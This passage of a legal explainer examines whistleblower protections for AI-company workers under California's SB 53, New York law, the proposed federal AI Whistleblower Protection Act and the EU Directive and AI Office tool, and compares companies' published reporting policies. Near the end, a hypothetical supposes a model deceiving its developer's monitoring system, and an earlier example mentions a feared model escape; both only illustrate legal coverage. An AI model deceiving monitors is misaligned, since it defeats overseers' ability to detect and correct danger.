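Connecticut also has an unusual statute that extends free-speech rights to private workplaces. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's highest court held that the statute can protect what employees say as part of their jobs if they are speaking about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. This could help an AI engineer whose warning falls below SB 5's threshold. But a free-speech claim is less predictable than one under an ordinary whistleblower law, because courts also weigh the employer's interests.

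### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill would protect AI workers across the country, including those in states with weak laws. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the two kinds of problem the bill covers. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or an inadequate response to a specific risk that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is a weakness that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal the technology.

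OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes both the federal bill and SB 53 as meaningful expansions of older law. The federal bill has no minimum number of victims and is not limited to safety staff. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, two groups that want the bill strengthened, says it also covers former employees and independent contractors but extends coverage no further.

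The federal bill's coverage of national security and theft would fill a gap. Suppose a security engineer finds that hundreds of people can copy a model's weights without leaving a trace. To be protected under section 740, the engineer would have to explain how a theft could endanger public health or safety, or identify a broken rule, while the federal bill would protect a report of the weakness alone.

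The bill is narrower than section 740 in one respect. AIWI and CARMA point out that it covers a "substantial and specific danger", but that the reference to an "appropriate response" limits this protection. An employee would have to believe both that the danger exists and that the company has failed to deal with it properly. If an engineer called a regulator the day after discovering that a model can help make a nerve agent, the company could argue that it was still deciding how to respond. In New York, the engineer would need to establish only a reasonable belief in the danger.

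One argument for the narrower wording is that companies look for dangerous capabilities on purpose, and might be less willing to look if the law treated each discovery as grounds for an outside report. But employees often have to judge whether senior managers' response to a problem is adequate without knowing what that response is. The bill's "reasonable belief" standard reduces this difficulty, since an employee who asked and got no answer could reasonably conclude that nobody was acting.

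The bill's first category also covers only violations of federal law. A company that ignores its published safety framework breaks state law in California, and from January in New York, but may not break any federal statute. The bill would therefore add to the state protections but could not replace them.

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors, among them the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Christopher Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The only later step it records is referral to the Senate's labour committee the same day. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

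Congress could also protect whistleblowers through a larger bill. In 2026 the options included an amendment to the annual defence bill and a draft called the Great American AI Act. However, a broad AI bill could both help and harm whistleblowers, because Congress could combine new federal protections with a clause that overrides state law.

### Whether federal law could displace the state protections

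Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution, a principle called preemption. The Trump administration wants to use it against state AI laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that a later policy framework calls for preemption of state laws regulating "AI development". The firm thinks California's and New York's frontier laws could be prime targets.

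An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Companies must comply with these acts, and employees can rely on them, until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. A federal whistleblower law would not normally displace state protections either. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, which protects people who report corporate fraud, expressly preserves employees' rights under state law.

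The danger for whistleblowers comes from a clause aimed at AI regulation in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 that July. The House text made an exception for laws that apply in the same way to AI and to other technology. If a future clause did the same, its effects on whistleblowers would differ greatly from one law to another:

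- **Duties for developers**, such as those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would be the most likely to fall, because they apply only to AI companies.
- **AI whistleblower rules** in California, Illinois and Connecticut would be open to dispute. The states could argue that these rules govern employment and not AI. Companies could reply that they apply only to frontier developers and depend on definitions of AI risk.
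- **General whistleblower laws**, such as sections 740 and 1102.5, would probably survive, because they apply to employers in every industry.

Even a general whistleblower law would protect fewer reports if Congress overrode the duty to follow a safety framework, because ignoring the framework would no longer be a violation that an employee could report. Most engineers in California would again be protected only if they could find a breach of some other law, as in 2024. An engineer in New York could still report a substantial and specific danger, since that part of section 740 does not depend on any AI law.

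## Reporting inside the company

California requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports about catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. The EU requires an internal channel at companies with 50 or more workers but lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Neither law requires workers to use the company's channel before going to an authority.

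Most whistleblowers seem to report inside the company first. *AI Companies*, AIWI's open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients had first raised the problem internally.

An internal report can be risky because it often reveals the whistleblower's identity, which the company needs to know to retaliate against them. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) states that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the person had first reported internally. This figure doesn't measure how often internal reports lead to retaliation. If most whistleblowers start internally, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if internal reports are no riskier than others.

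### What California requires

Section 1107.1(d) of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights, by workplace poster or yearly written notice. A company that is unsure who is covered can notify everyone.

Section 1107.1(e) requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any actions taken in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

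The company has to be able to send the monthly update to someone whose name it doesn't know, so in practice it needs something like a web platform that gives each reporter a private login. A suggestion box or a one-way web form wouldn't let it reply. A worker who never logs in again will miss the updates and any questions from the investigator.

The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly sharing the most important feature of the channel, because the board learns what employees are worried about and how managers responded. The company must share the reports and responses themselves, so a slide with only the number of cases would not be enough.

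If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but must still share it with the other officers and directors. This exception is a limited safeguard because it does not forbid anyone to show the accused person the report. It also does not cover a research manager who is not an officer, or the person who runs the channel. A careful company would deny access to anyone whom a report accuses, and would send complaints about the channel's own staff to a board committee.

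Companies should also check that the right person receives the reports. Section 1107.1(a) protects internal reports to someone with authority over the employee, or to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A compliance officer who handles every kind of complaint may be neither. A dismissed researcher could argue that the officer is a covered employee because handling reports about critical safety incidents is a way of addressing their risk. A court would probably be reluctant to hold that employees lost protection by using the company's official channel, but the company can remove the doubt by writing responsibility for addressing that risk into the officer's job description. The problem hardly arises for reports of violations, because section 1102.5 protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate.

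### What the EU requires

Article 8 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive applies to each "legal entity" with 50 or more workers. A San Francisco developer's French subsidiary with 30 employees is therefore not covered, however large its parent is, unless France has chosen to cover smaller companies in that line of business. Companies with 50 to 249 workers can share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Any company can hire an outside firm to run its reporting channel, but the firm must meet the same standards.

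The company must open the channel to its own workers and may choose to open it to contractors and former employees. If it doesn't, a self-employed red-teamer may have to report directly to an authority.

Under Article 9, a company must:

- keep confidential the identity of the person reporting and of anyone else the report mentions, and keep unauthorised staff out of the channel;
- acknowledge the report within seven days;
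- appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up and stay in touch with the person who made it;
- give that person feedback within three months of the acknowledgement;
- explain clearly how to report to an authority instead.

The company must accept reports in writing, orally, or both. If it accepts oral reports, a worker can ask for an in-person meeting.

Feedback means telling the worker what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company doesn't have to finish its investigation within three months. It could write in June that it is repeating a test and expects results in July, as long as it gives its reasons. It can also close the case, but it would have to explain why.

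Article 6 of the Directive lets each member state decide how companies must treat anonymous reports. Germany's statute encourages companies to deal with them but doesn't require a channel for making them. An engineer in Munich who leaves an unsigned letter for the compliance team therefore can't count on an investigation. But if the company later identifies and punishes the engineer, the Directive gives the same protection as if the letter had been signed.

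California's SB 53, by contrast, guarantees a way to report anonymously, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law sets no confidentiality rules for the channel. An employee who gives their name has no assurance under SB 53 about who else will learn it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act's official code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), is voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture" under Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter. One example of such a culture, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy readily available, "such as by publishing it on their website". Another is having internal channels that staff use and the company responds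 to appropriately, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The measure also lists not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

These are only examples, so a developer that keeps its policy on an internal website has not clearly broken the Code. A worker whose company has no working reporting channel should cite the national law that implements the Directive, because that law is binding.

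The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the whistleblower commitments. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and its European subsidiaries with 50 or more workers still need internal reporting channels.

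### One report under both laws

Suppose a large frontier developer runs one anonymous reporting channel for its San Francisco headquarters and a 200-employee subsidiary in Munich. On 1 March 2027, someone reports that the company released a model without the outside evaluation that its published safety framework promises. The company can't tell which office the person works in, so it is safest to meet both the California and German deadlines.

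| Date in 2027 | What the company must do | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Acknowledge the report | EU |
| 31 March | Share the report with officers and directors, on a strict reading | California |
| 1 April | Send the first monthly update | California |
| 1 May | Send the second update | California |
| 1 June | Send the third update | California |
| 8 June | Give feedback on what it has done or plans to do, and why | EU |
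| 30 June | Share the report if it has not yet done so, and share later responses | California |
| 1 July, then monthly | Send further updates while the investigation continues | California |

SB 53 doesn't define "monthly" or "quarter", so the California dates are based on months from the date of the report and on calendar quarters. A company that had already briefed its board in February might argue that it had met its duty for the first quarter and could wait until 30 June. The directors would then not hear about a possibly dangerous release for four months, so a sensible company would tell them in March.

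If the company acknowledges the report on 3 March, the Directive requires feedback by 3 June. If it never sends an acknowledgement, the three months run from the end of the seven-day period, so feedback is due by 8 June, the latest possible date.

A company can satisfy both laws with one process. The update on 1 June also serves as the EU feedback if it explains what the company has done and why, and if the company acknowledged the report no earlier than 1 March. The worker should record the same dates, since a missed deadline is a good reason to stop waiting for the company and go to an authority.

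### Good faith and reasonable cause

California sets a lower bar for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. A covered employee may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a qualifying danger or violation, but section 1107.1(a) protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief.

An employee needs only an honest belief to use the channel, but the belief must also be reasonable to support a claim under section 1107.1(a). For example, a researcher might read one strange transcript and sincerely conclude that a model is about to escape and kill thousands of people, when anyone else on the team would recognise a harmless software fault. The researcher may use the channel, but has no claim under that section if the company works out who sent the report and dismisses them. The Institute for Law & AI identified this mismatch.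 The Directive avoids it by having no separate test for using the channel.

The researcher could argue that a process is not "reasonable" if the company punishes people for using it as the law allows. That is a fair reading of section 1107.1(e), but relying on it is risky.

A company could close the gap by promising not to punish anyone who reports in good faith. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) appears to do this, but it defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", so it would not help the researcher either. In other ways the policy is more generous than SB 53. It protects people who raise concerns about any risk of harm from the company's AI, with no minimum number of victims, and it covers contractors. However, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly provide for them.

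SB 53 does not guarantee access to the channel for employees outside the covered group. The Institute thinks section 1102.5 protects their reports of violations if the company lets them use the channel, because it leads to people with authority to investigate.

### How a company can identify an anonymous reporter

The best way to show reasonable cause is to give details, such as which test the model failed, the date, and the results. Those details also help the company identify who wrote the report. If six people saw the results and only one objected at a meeting, leaving that person's name off the report offers little protection.

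The Institute expects that companies could identify many internal whistleblowers, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. OpenAI's policy states that the company has no access to metadata that would reveal an anonymous reporter's identity. This helps against technical tracing, but a manager could still recognise a writing style or a familiar complaint.

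A company can make reporters harder to identify by opening the channel to everyone, including contractors, so that more people could have written any given report. It can also forbid attempts to identify reporters, and it can remove revealing details before sending a report to officers and directors. SB 53 does not address this editing, but removing such details fits the purpose of an anonymous process as long as the substance of the concern remains.

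Workers can reduce the risk by leaving out how they learned something when the facts are enough. They can also begin with a short report and ask who will read the details before supplying them. But a report that is too vague may not lead to any action, and OpenAI's policy warns that the company might be unable to investigate one.

### When company lawyers run the channel

SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. A company could arguably comply by sending every report to its in-house lawyers, or to an executive whose decisions employees are likely to complain about. The Institute warns that either arrangement could deter people from reporting.

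Company lawyers represent the company, not the employee, and their department may help defend the case if the employee later sues over retaliation. AIWI adds that a company might claim attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence out of court. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, tells insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those that a legal department handles.

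Involving lawyers can help, because they know how to preserve evidence and can recognise a violation that an engineer might miss. Under the Directive's recitals, a legal officer could be the impartial handler in a smaller company. The risk is lower if lawyers only advise and someone who answers to a board committee decides what to investigate. An employee who wants confidential legal advice should get it from a lawyer outside the company before reporting.

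Article 9 of the Directive is a useful benchmark for what "reasonable" should mean in California. A developer with a sizeable European subsidiary must already acknowledge reports there within a week and appoint an impartial person to handle them, so it would have trouble justifying weaker procedures for its Californian staff.

### What the companies have published

SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel, but not to publish the policy behind it. As of January 2026, OpenAI had published a general whistleblowing policy and Anthropic a partial one, while AIWI found none from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Much of what is known about those three comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which collects companies' own survey answers but has none from Meta.

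#### OpenAI

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that version for sending reports through the legal team. The version of 12 January 2026 gives the main role in handling reports to the compliance team, which manages an anonymous reporting service called the Integrity Line. AIWI judged that the revision wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but found it unclear how independent the compliance team is from lawyers and executives.

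OpenAI's policy treats "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns" differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review has finished. The policy says this review is not "a formal investigation in nature", whereas SB 53 requires monthly updates on the company's "investigation" of a catastrophic danger.

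A failure to follow OpenAI's safety framework could fall into either category. The policy lists it as an AI safety concern, but it also violates California law, which counts as misconduct. An employee who reports such a failure should therefore describe it as both and mention SB 53 by name.

AIWI found no commitment in the policy to monthly updates or quarterly reports to the board, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without putting them in the policy. AIWI also inferred that OpenAI might regard all its employees as covered employees under SB 53, because the policy is open to all of them. That inference is doubtful. The policy is also open to contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover, so access to it does not show that OpenAI considers someone protected by the law.

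#### Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI, people could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service, and reports went to the executive responsible for those rules. Reports about that executive went to the company's president. The policy seemed to let research partners and outside evaluators use the channel too.

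The channel did not cover other misconduct or violations of law, which Anthropic said it handled under policies it had not published. A channel limited to one set of company rules would not satisfy SB 53, which also requires large developers to accept reports of catastrophic dangers even when nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy did cover reports of this kind.

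Anthropic (2026) posted an updated version on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help someone who isn't yet sure enough to make a report.

#### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy, citing Google's code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that the code describes ways to raise concerns, but that the full policy is not public. In its survey answers, Google DeepMind claimed the most demanding deadlines of any company: acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. Outsiders can't check those commitments without the full policy. AIWI also cites a study of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands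 that ranked Google in the bottom three.

xAI reported that its unpublished policy covered violations of law, but did not select safety concerns that break no rule. It accepted anonymous reports, with no specified technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and set no deadlines. If xAI is a large frontier developer and did not change this policy before 2026, its channel is narrower than SB 53 requires.

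Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. Meta does link publicly to a reporting service. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

#### Whether the channels work

A published policy shows what a company promises, but not how it treats the people who report. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve those reports and what happens to the people who make them. It found no major AI company that did this. In its policy, Anthropic at least promises monitoring and internal and external reviews.

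AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies, which linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits, since better-run companies may encourage more people to speak up, but it is a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as a sign of safety. A developer could learn more by asking its staff in an anonymous survey whether they know about the reporting channel and would use it.

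### What insiders think of the channels

AIWI has surveyed and interviewed people at frontier companies but has published little detail about the results. It reports, without giving a percentage, that "a large share" of interviewees did not know about or understand their company's internal system. One survey respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone attended training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage people from finding out how the channel works.

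The only clear figure is in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, where Ganz and Koch report that 100% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, so the figure may represent only a few people. AIWI also campaigns for better whistleblower protection, and people who distrust the existing system may be more likely to answer its survey. The survey is good evidence that some insiders distrust official channels, but not of how many do.

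AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use, and includes questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so the results may not show whether staff trust one company's channel more than another's.

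## Reporting to an authority

Workers in the EU and California can report to an authority without first telling their company. In New York they usually have to tell a supervisor first, although section 740 allows five exceptions. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports and has set itself deadlines for replying. California and New York set no such deadlines, and neither guarantees that a whistleblower's name will stay secret.

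### Whether the company must hear first

Article 10 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive lets people report to an authority after using the company's channel or "by directly reporting through external reporting channels". Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reports first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. Because that duty falls on governments, an engineer in Munich who skips the company's channel keeps the same protection.

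California's section 1107.1(a), which FindLaw reproduces, lists the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company as recipients of reports. Neither that section nor section 1102.5 requires employees to report internally before going to an authority.

Section 740 in New York is stricter. It protects a disclosure to a public body only if the employee has made a good-faith effort to bring the problem to a supervisor's attention and has given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. The employee can skip this step if:

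- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead someone to destroy evidence or conceal the practice;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to anyone;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it.

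The first and last exceptions will probably matter most to AI workers, though the third could apply to a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice. The last is safer to rely on than the first because it depends on what the employee reasonably believed, whereas the first applies only where "there is" an imminent and serious danger. Under the first, a court could hold that an employee who was reasonably mistaken about the danger should have gone to a supervisor. A researcher whose manager read the failed test results and scheduled the release anyway can use the last exception without proving how dangerous the model is.

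Section 740 does not define "reasonable opportunity". A few hours might be enough if the company only has to postpone a release planned for the next day, but an employee who complains about weak security on Monday and calls a regulator on Tuesday has probably not waited long enough.

The rule also makes it hard to stay anonymous. Under the rule, a supervisor is someone who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the problem. If a regulator later contacts the company, an employee who has complained to that person is the obvious suspect. An anonymous message through the company's channel might satisfy the rule if it reaches a manager with authority to correct the problem, but the employee would later have to prove that they sent it, which a dated copy would help them do.

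The requirement to tell the employer first applies only to employees who take information to a public body on their own initiative. If a public body is already investigating the practice, an employee can answer its questions without telling the employer first.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission opened the AI Office's tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. One insider AIWI had surveyed wanted a channel where sharing information was clearly "both authorized and appropriate".

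#### Who can use it

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's FAQ, which lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies. AIWI also lists suppliers. Workers outside the EU can use the tool, but doing so does not normally give them EU protection.

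The provider must supply either a general-purpose model or an AI system that the AI Office supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office has exclusive power over systems built on a model from the same company or group, and over systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated. National authorities still supervise some exceptions, such as critical infrastructure.

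This means the AI Office usually supervises both a frontier developer's model and the developer's chatbot. If a recruitment firm builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, its employees should normally take concerns about the tool to a national authority.

#### What to send

*Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists four subjects that reports can cover: banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* adds that the EU's tool accepts reports about the internal governance of AI companies.

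People can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They do not need proof of a violation, and AIWI expects the AI Office to assess a concern and give feedback even if no violation has occurred. The tool is therefore useful to someone unsure whether they have seen a breach, although the Directive protects them only if they have reason to suspect one.

In a guide for AI workers on the Directive, Koivula and Koch recommend setting out a timeline, sticking to facts and naming the rule that the company may have broken. A worker at a model developer could, for example, identify the model, the missing evaluation and the release date, and mention Article 55 of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch also advise workers to use their own email and devices, because employers may monitor work accounts and equipment.

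A commercial platform called Integrity Line hosts the form. OpenAI uses the same name for its internal reporting service, so an OpenAI employee who searches for "Integrity Line" could report to the company by mistake. It is safer to reach the form through the Commission's own page.

#### The inbox and the deadlines

The tool gives each whistleblower a secure inbox. According to the European Commission, they can use it to follow the progress of their report and answer questions while remaining anonymous. Being able to answer questions matters because a first report rarely contains everything an investigator needs. If the AI Office asks which version of a model failed a test and nobody answers, it may be unable to continue investigating.

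According to Pingen, the AI Office has seven working days to confirm that it has received a report and 14 working days to tell the person whether it has the power to handle the case. AIWI gives the first deadline as "7 days". Pingen's account is more precise and probably right, while AIWI seems to have shortened the phrase or borrowed it from the Directive. Article 11 of the Directive gives national authorities seven days, which under EU law would normally include weekends and holidays.

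The table shows when each deadline would fall for a report that arrives on Monday 1 March 2027, if each period runs from that day.

| What the AI Office does | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms receipt | 7 working days | 10 March |
| States whether it can handle the case | 14 working days | 19 March |
| Gives feedback on what it is doing | 3 months | 1 June |
| Gives feedback in an exceptional case | 6 months | 1 September |

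If the deadlines are counted in calendar days, the first two would fall on 8 and 15 March. Hearing nothing by 8 March therefore does not necessarily mean that the AI Office has ignored the report. Only the three-month deadline can later help someone justify going public, and it is the same whether the shorter deadlines are counted in calendar or working days. As with a company's channel, feedback may come before the investigation is over.

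These deadlines are commitments that a whistleblower cannot easily enforce. Articles 11 and 12 of the Directive bind national authorities, and AIWI notes that the AI Office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily. An EU citizen or resident could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies but cannot order them to act.

#### Who sees the report

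At the launch, AIWI reported that three dedicated staff received all reports and needed the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Pingen mentions certified encryption and restricted access within the AI Office. AIWI calls the framework promising but could not check how it works in practice.

These measures do more to keep a whistleblower's name confidential than to stop the company from working out who they are. If the AI Office opens an investigation, it may have to show the company some of its evidence so the company can defend itself. PPC Land found that the privacy statement for a separate complaints channel gives companies access to the file for this reason. The AI Office could remove the whistleblower's name from a memo before disclosing it, but if only four people received the memo, the company would have a short list of suspects.

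A whistleblower can ask about this through the inbox before uploading anything distinctive. Sometimes the safest course is to describe a document and let the AI Office use its power to request it from the company. This works less well if managers might destroy the document first.

### Why a report to the AI Office counts under the Directive

Most of the Directive's rules on external reports concern national authorities, but Article 6(4) also protects people who report to the relevant EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". A company therefore cannot argue that a worker lost protection by writing to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

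A researcher in Paris can therefore report directly to the AI Office, as they could to a French authority. In court, they would rely on the French provisions that implement Article 6(4).

The word "relevant" limits the choice of EU body. The AI Office clearly qualifies for reports about general-purpose models, because it enforces the AI Act's rules on them. A private email to a member of the European Parliament is much more doubtful, since one member is not an EU institution and cannot enforce the Act.

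Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool opened, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which could then refer cases to EU bodies. As written, Article 6(4) gives the same protection from retaliation whether someone reports to a national authority or an EU body. There are still two reasons to report to a national authority. A member state may have implemented Article 6(4) badly, and an employer would then have less room to dispute protection for a report made to the national authority. National authorities also have binding duties to whistleblowers, while the AI Office has only made promises.

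The AI Office will usually be the better place to report a breach of a model developer's duties, because a national authority would have to pass the report on. A worker who is unsure about their national law can report to both.

### The AI Office's complaint forms

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels that a worker could easily confuse with the whistleblower tool. Neither allows anonymity.

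| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | The model developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

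The complaint tool is a particularly poor choice for an employee of a frontier developer. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the developer's main duties. An employee who used the form to report a skipped evaluation would therefore reveal their identity in a complaint that the tool does not cover. They could still argue that Article 6(4) protects them because they reported to a relevant EU body.

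The third channel is for businesses, which complain by emailing a signed form, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file, according to PPC Land. If a developer hides a known fault from a firm that makes medical software, the firm can complain openly through this channel. An engineer at the firm may do better to use the whistleblower tool if they fear the firm will stay quiet to protect its access to the model. The engineer's contact with the developer through work is arguably enough of a professional connection to use that tool.

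### National authorities in the EU

Every member state must designate authorities to receive external reports. Under Article 11 of the Directive, those authorities must:

- acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the person asks them not to or an acknowledgement could reveal who the person is;
- follow up diligently;
- give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases;
- tell the person the final outcome of any investigation, under procedures in national law.

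National law can allow an authority to close a case about a clearly minor breach, or a repeated report with nothing new in it, but the authority must explain its decision. Closing a minor case does not remove the whistleblower's protection.

Article 12 requires these channels to accept both written and oral reports, and to offer an in-person meeting on request. Someone who finds it hard to explain a technical failure in writing may prefer to meet. The authority must keep the whistleblower's identity secret from everyone except authorised staff. It can disclose it without consent only where the law requires this for an investigation or court case, and it must normally warn the whistleblower first and explain why in writing.

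Each EU member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, so the AI Office's reporting tool may suit a worker who does not want to give their name.

The authorities vary by country. Koivula and Koch list the Federal Ombudsman in Belgium, the Defender of Rights in France, the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice in Germany, and the Protected Disclosures Commissioner in Ireland. The German office also advises people about protection before they report, and the Irish commissioner can help them work out whether a disclosure would qualify. These are general offices, so the person who answers may not understand an evaluation of a frontier model.

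If a worker reports to the wrong authority, that authority must forward the report securely to the right one and tell the worker it has done so. It may still be faster to go directly to a specialised authority, such as the data protection authority for a breach of privacy law.

### California: the Attorney General and federal authorities

If a catastrophic danger involves no broken rule, a covered employee can report it to either of two outside recipients, California's Attorney General or "a federal authority".

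#### The Attorney General's hotline

SB 53 allows covered employees to use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. It did not require a new channel for AI whistleblowers, although AIWI expected California to introduce one. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists the hotline's number as 1-800-952-5225 in its notice for employers.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* describes a hotline for possible violations of law and for companies' breaches of their duties to shareholders, investors or employees. That section alone would not cover a danger that involves neither, but SB 53 lets covered employees use the hotline for every kind of report that section 1107.1(a) protects. Other employees can call about violations.

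The Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. For a violation of SB 53, that authority should be the Attorney General's own office, because it enforces the act's penalties. It is less clear who should take a report of a danger that breaks no rule, since no California agency licenses frontier models or can simply order a developer to stop a release.

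SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to acknowledge a report, investigate it or give feedback. An employee who reports by phone may still not know months later whether anyone has read the notes of the call. They may later need to prove that they made the report, so it helps to record the date, what they said and who answered.

#### What counts as a federal authority

SB 53 does not define "a federal authority". The FBI and the Department of Justice clearly qualify. The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, should also qualify. It is less clear whether a member of Congress does, because "authority" suggests a body that can act on the report.

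The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also qualifies, and may be the best choice if the company has also misled its investors. AIWI notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme has its own protections, which require a separate procedure. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so reporting only to the Attorney General or the AI Office would not be enough.

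#### Why the Office of Emergency Services is a trap

Under SB 53, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and members of the public. An employee can report to the Office as a member of the public, but section 1107.1(a) does not list it among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected.

Section 1102.5 covers a wider range of recipients but a narrower range of subjects. It applies to disclosures to any "government or law enforcement agency" (quoted in Shouse Law's *Labor Code 1102.5*), but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation.

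| Recipient | Covered employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule | Any employee reports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General, including the hotline | Protected | Protected |
| Federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| Office of Emergency Services | Not protected | Protected |
| Other state or local agency | Not protected | Protected |

Suppose a model deceives its developer's monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and the company reports this to the Office of Emergency Services on time. A safety researcher thinks the company has played down the danger and sends the Office a second account. Unless the researcher has reason to think that the company's report was false or broke some other rule, the second account discloses no violation, and the company could dismiss the researcher without breaching either section. Section 1107.1(a) would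 have applied if the researcher had sent the same account to the Attorney General and the danger was specific and substantial.

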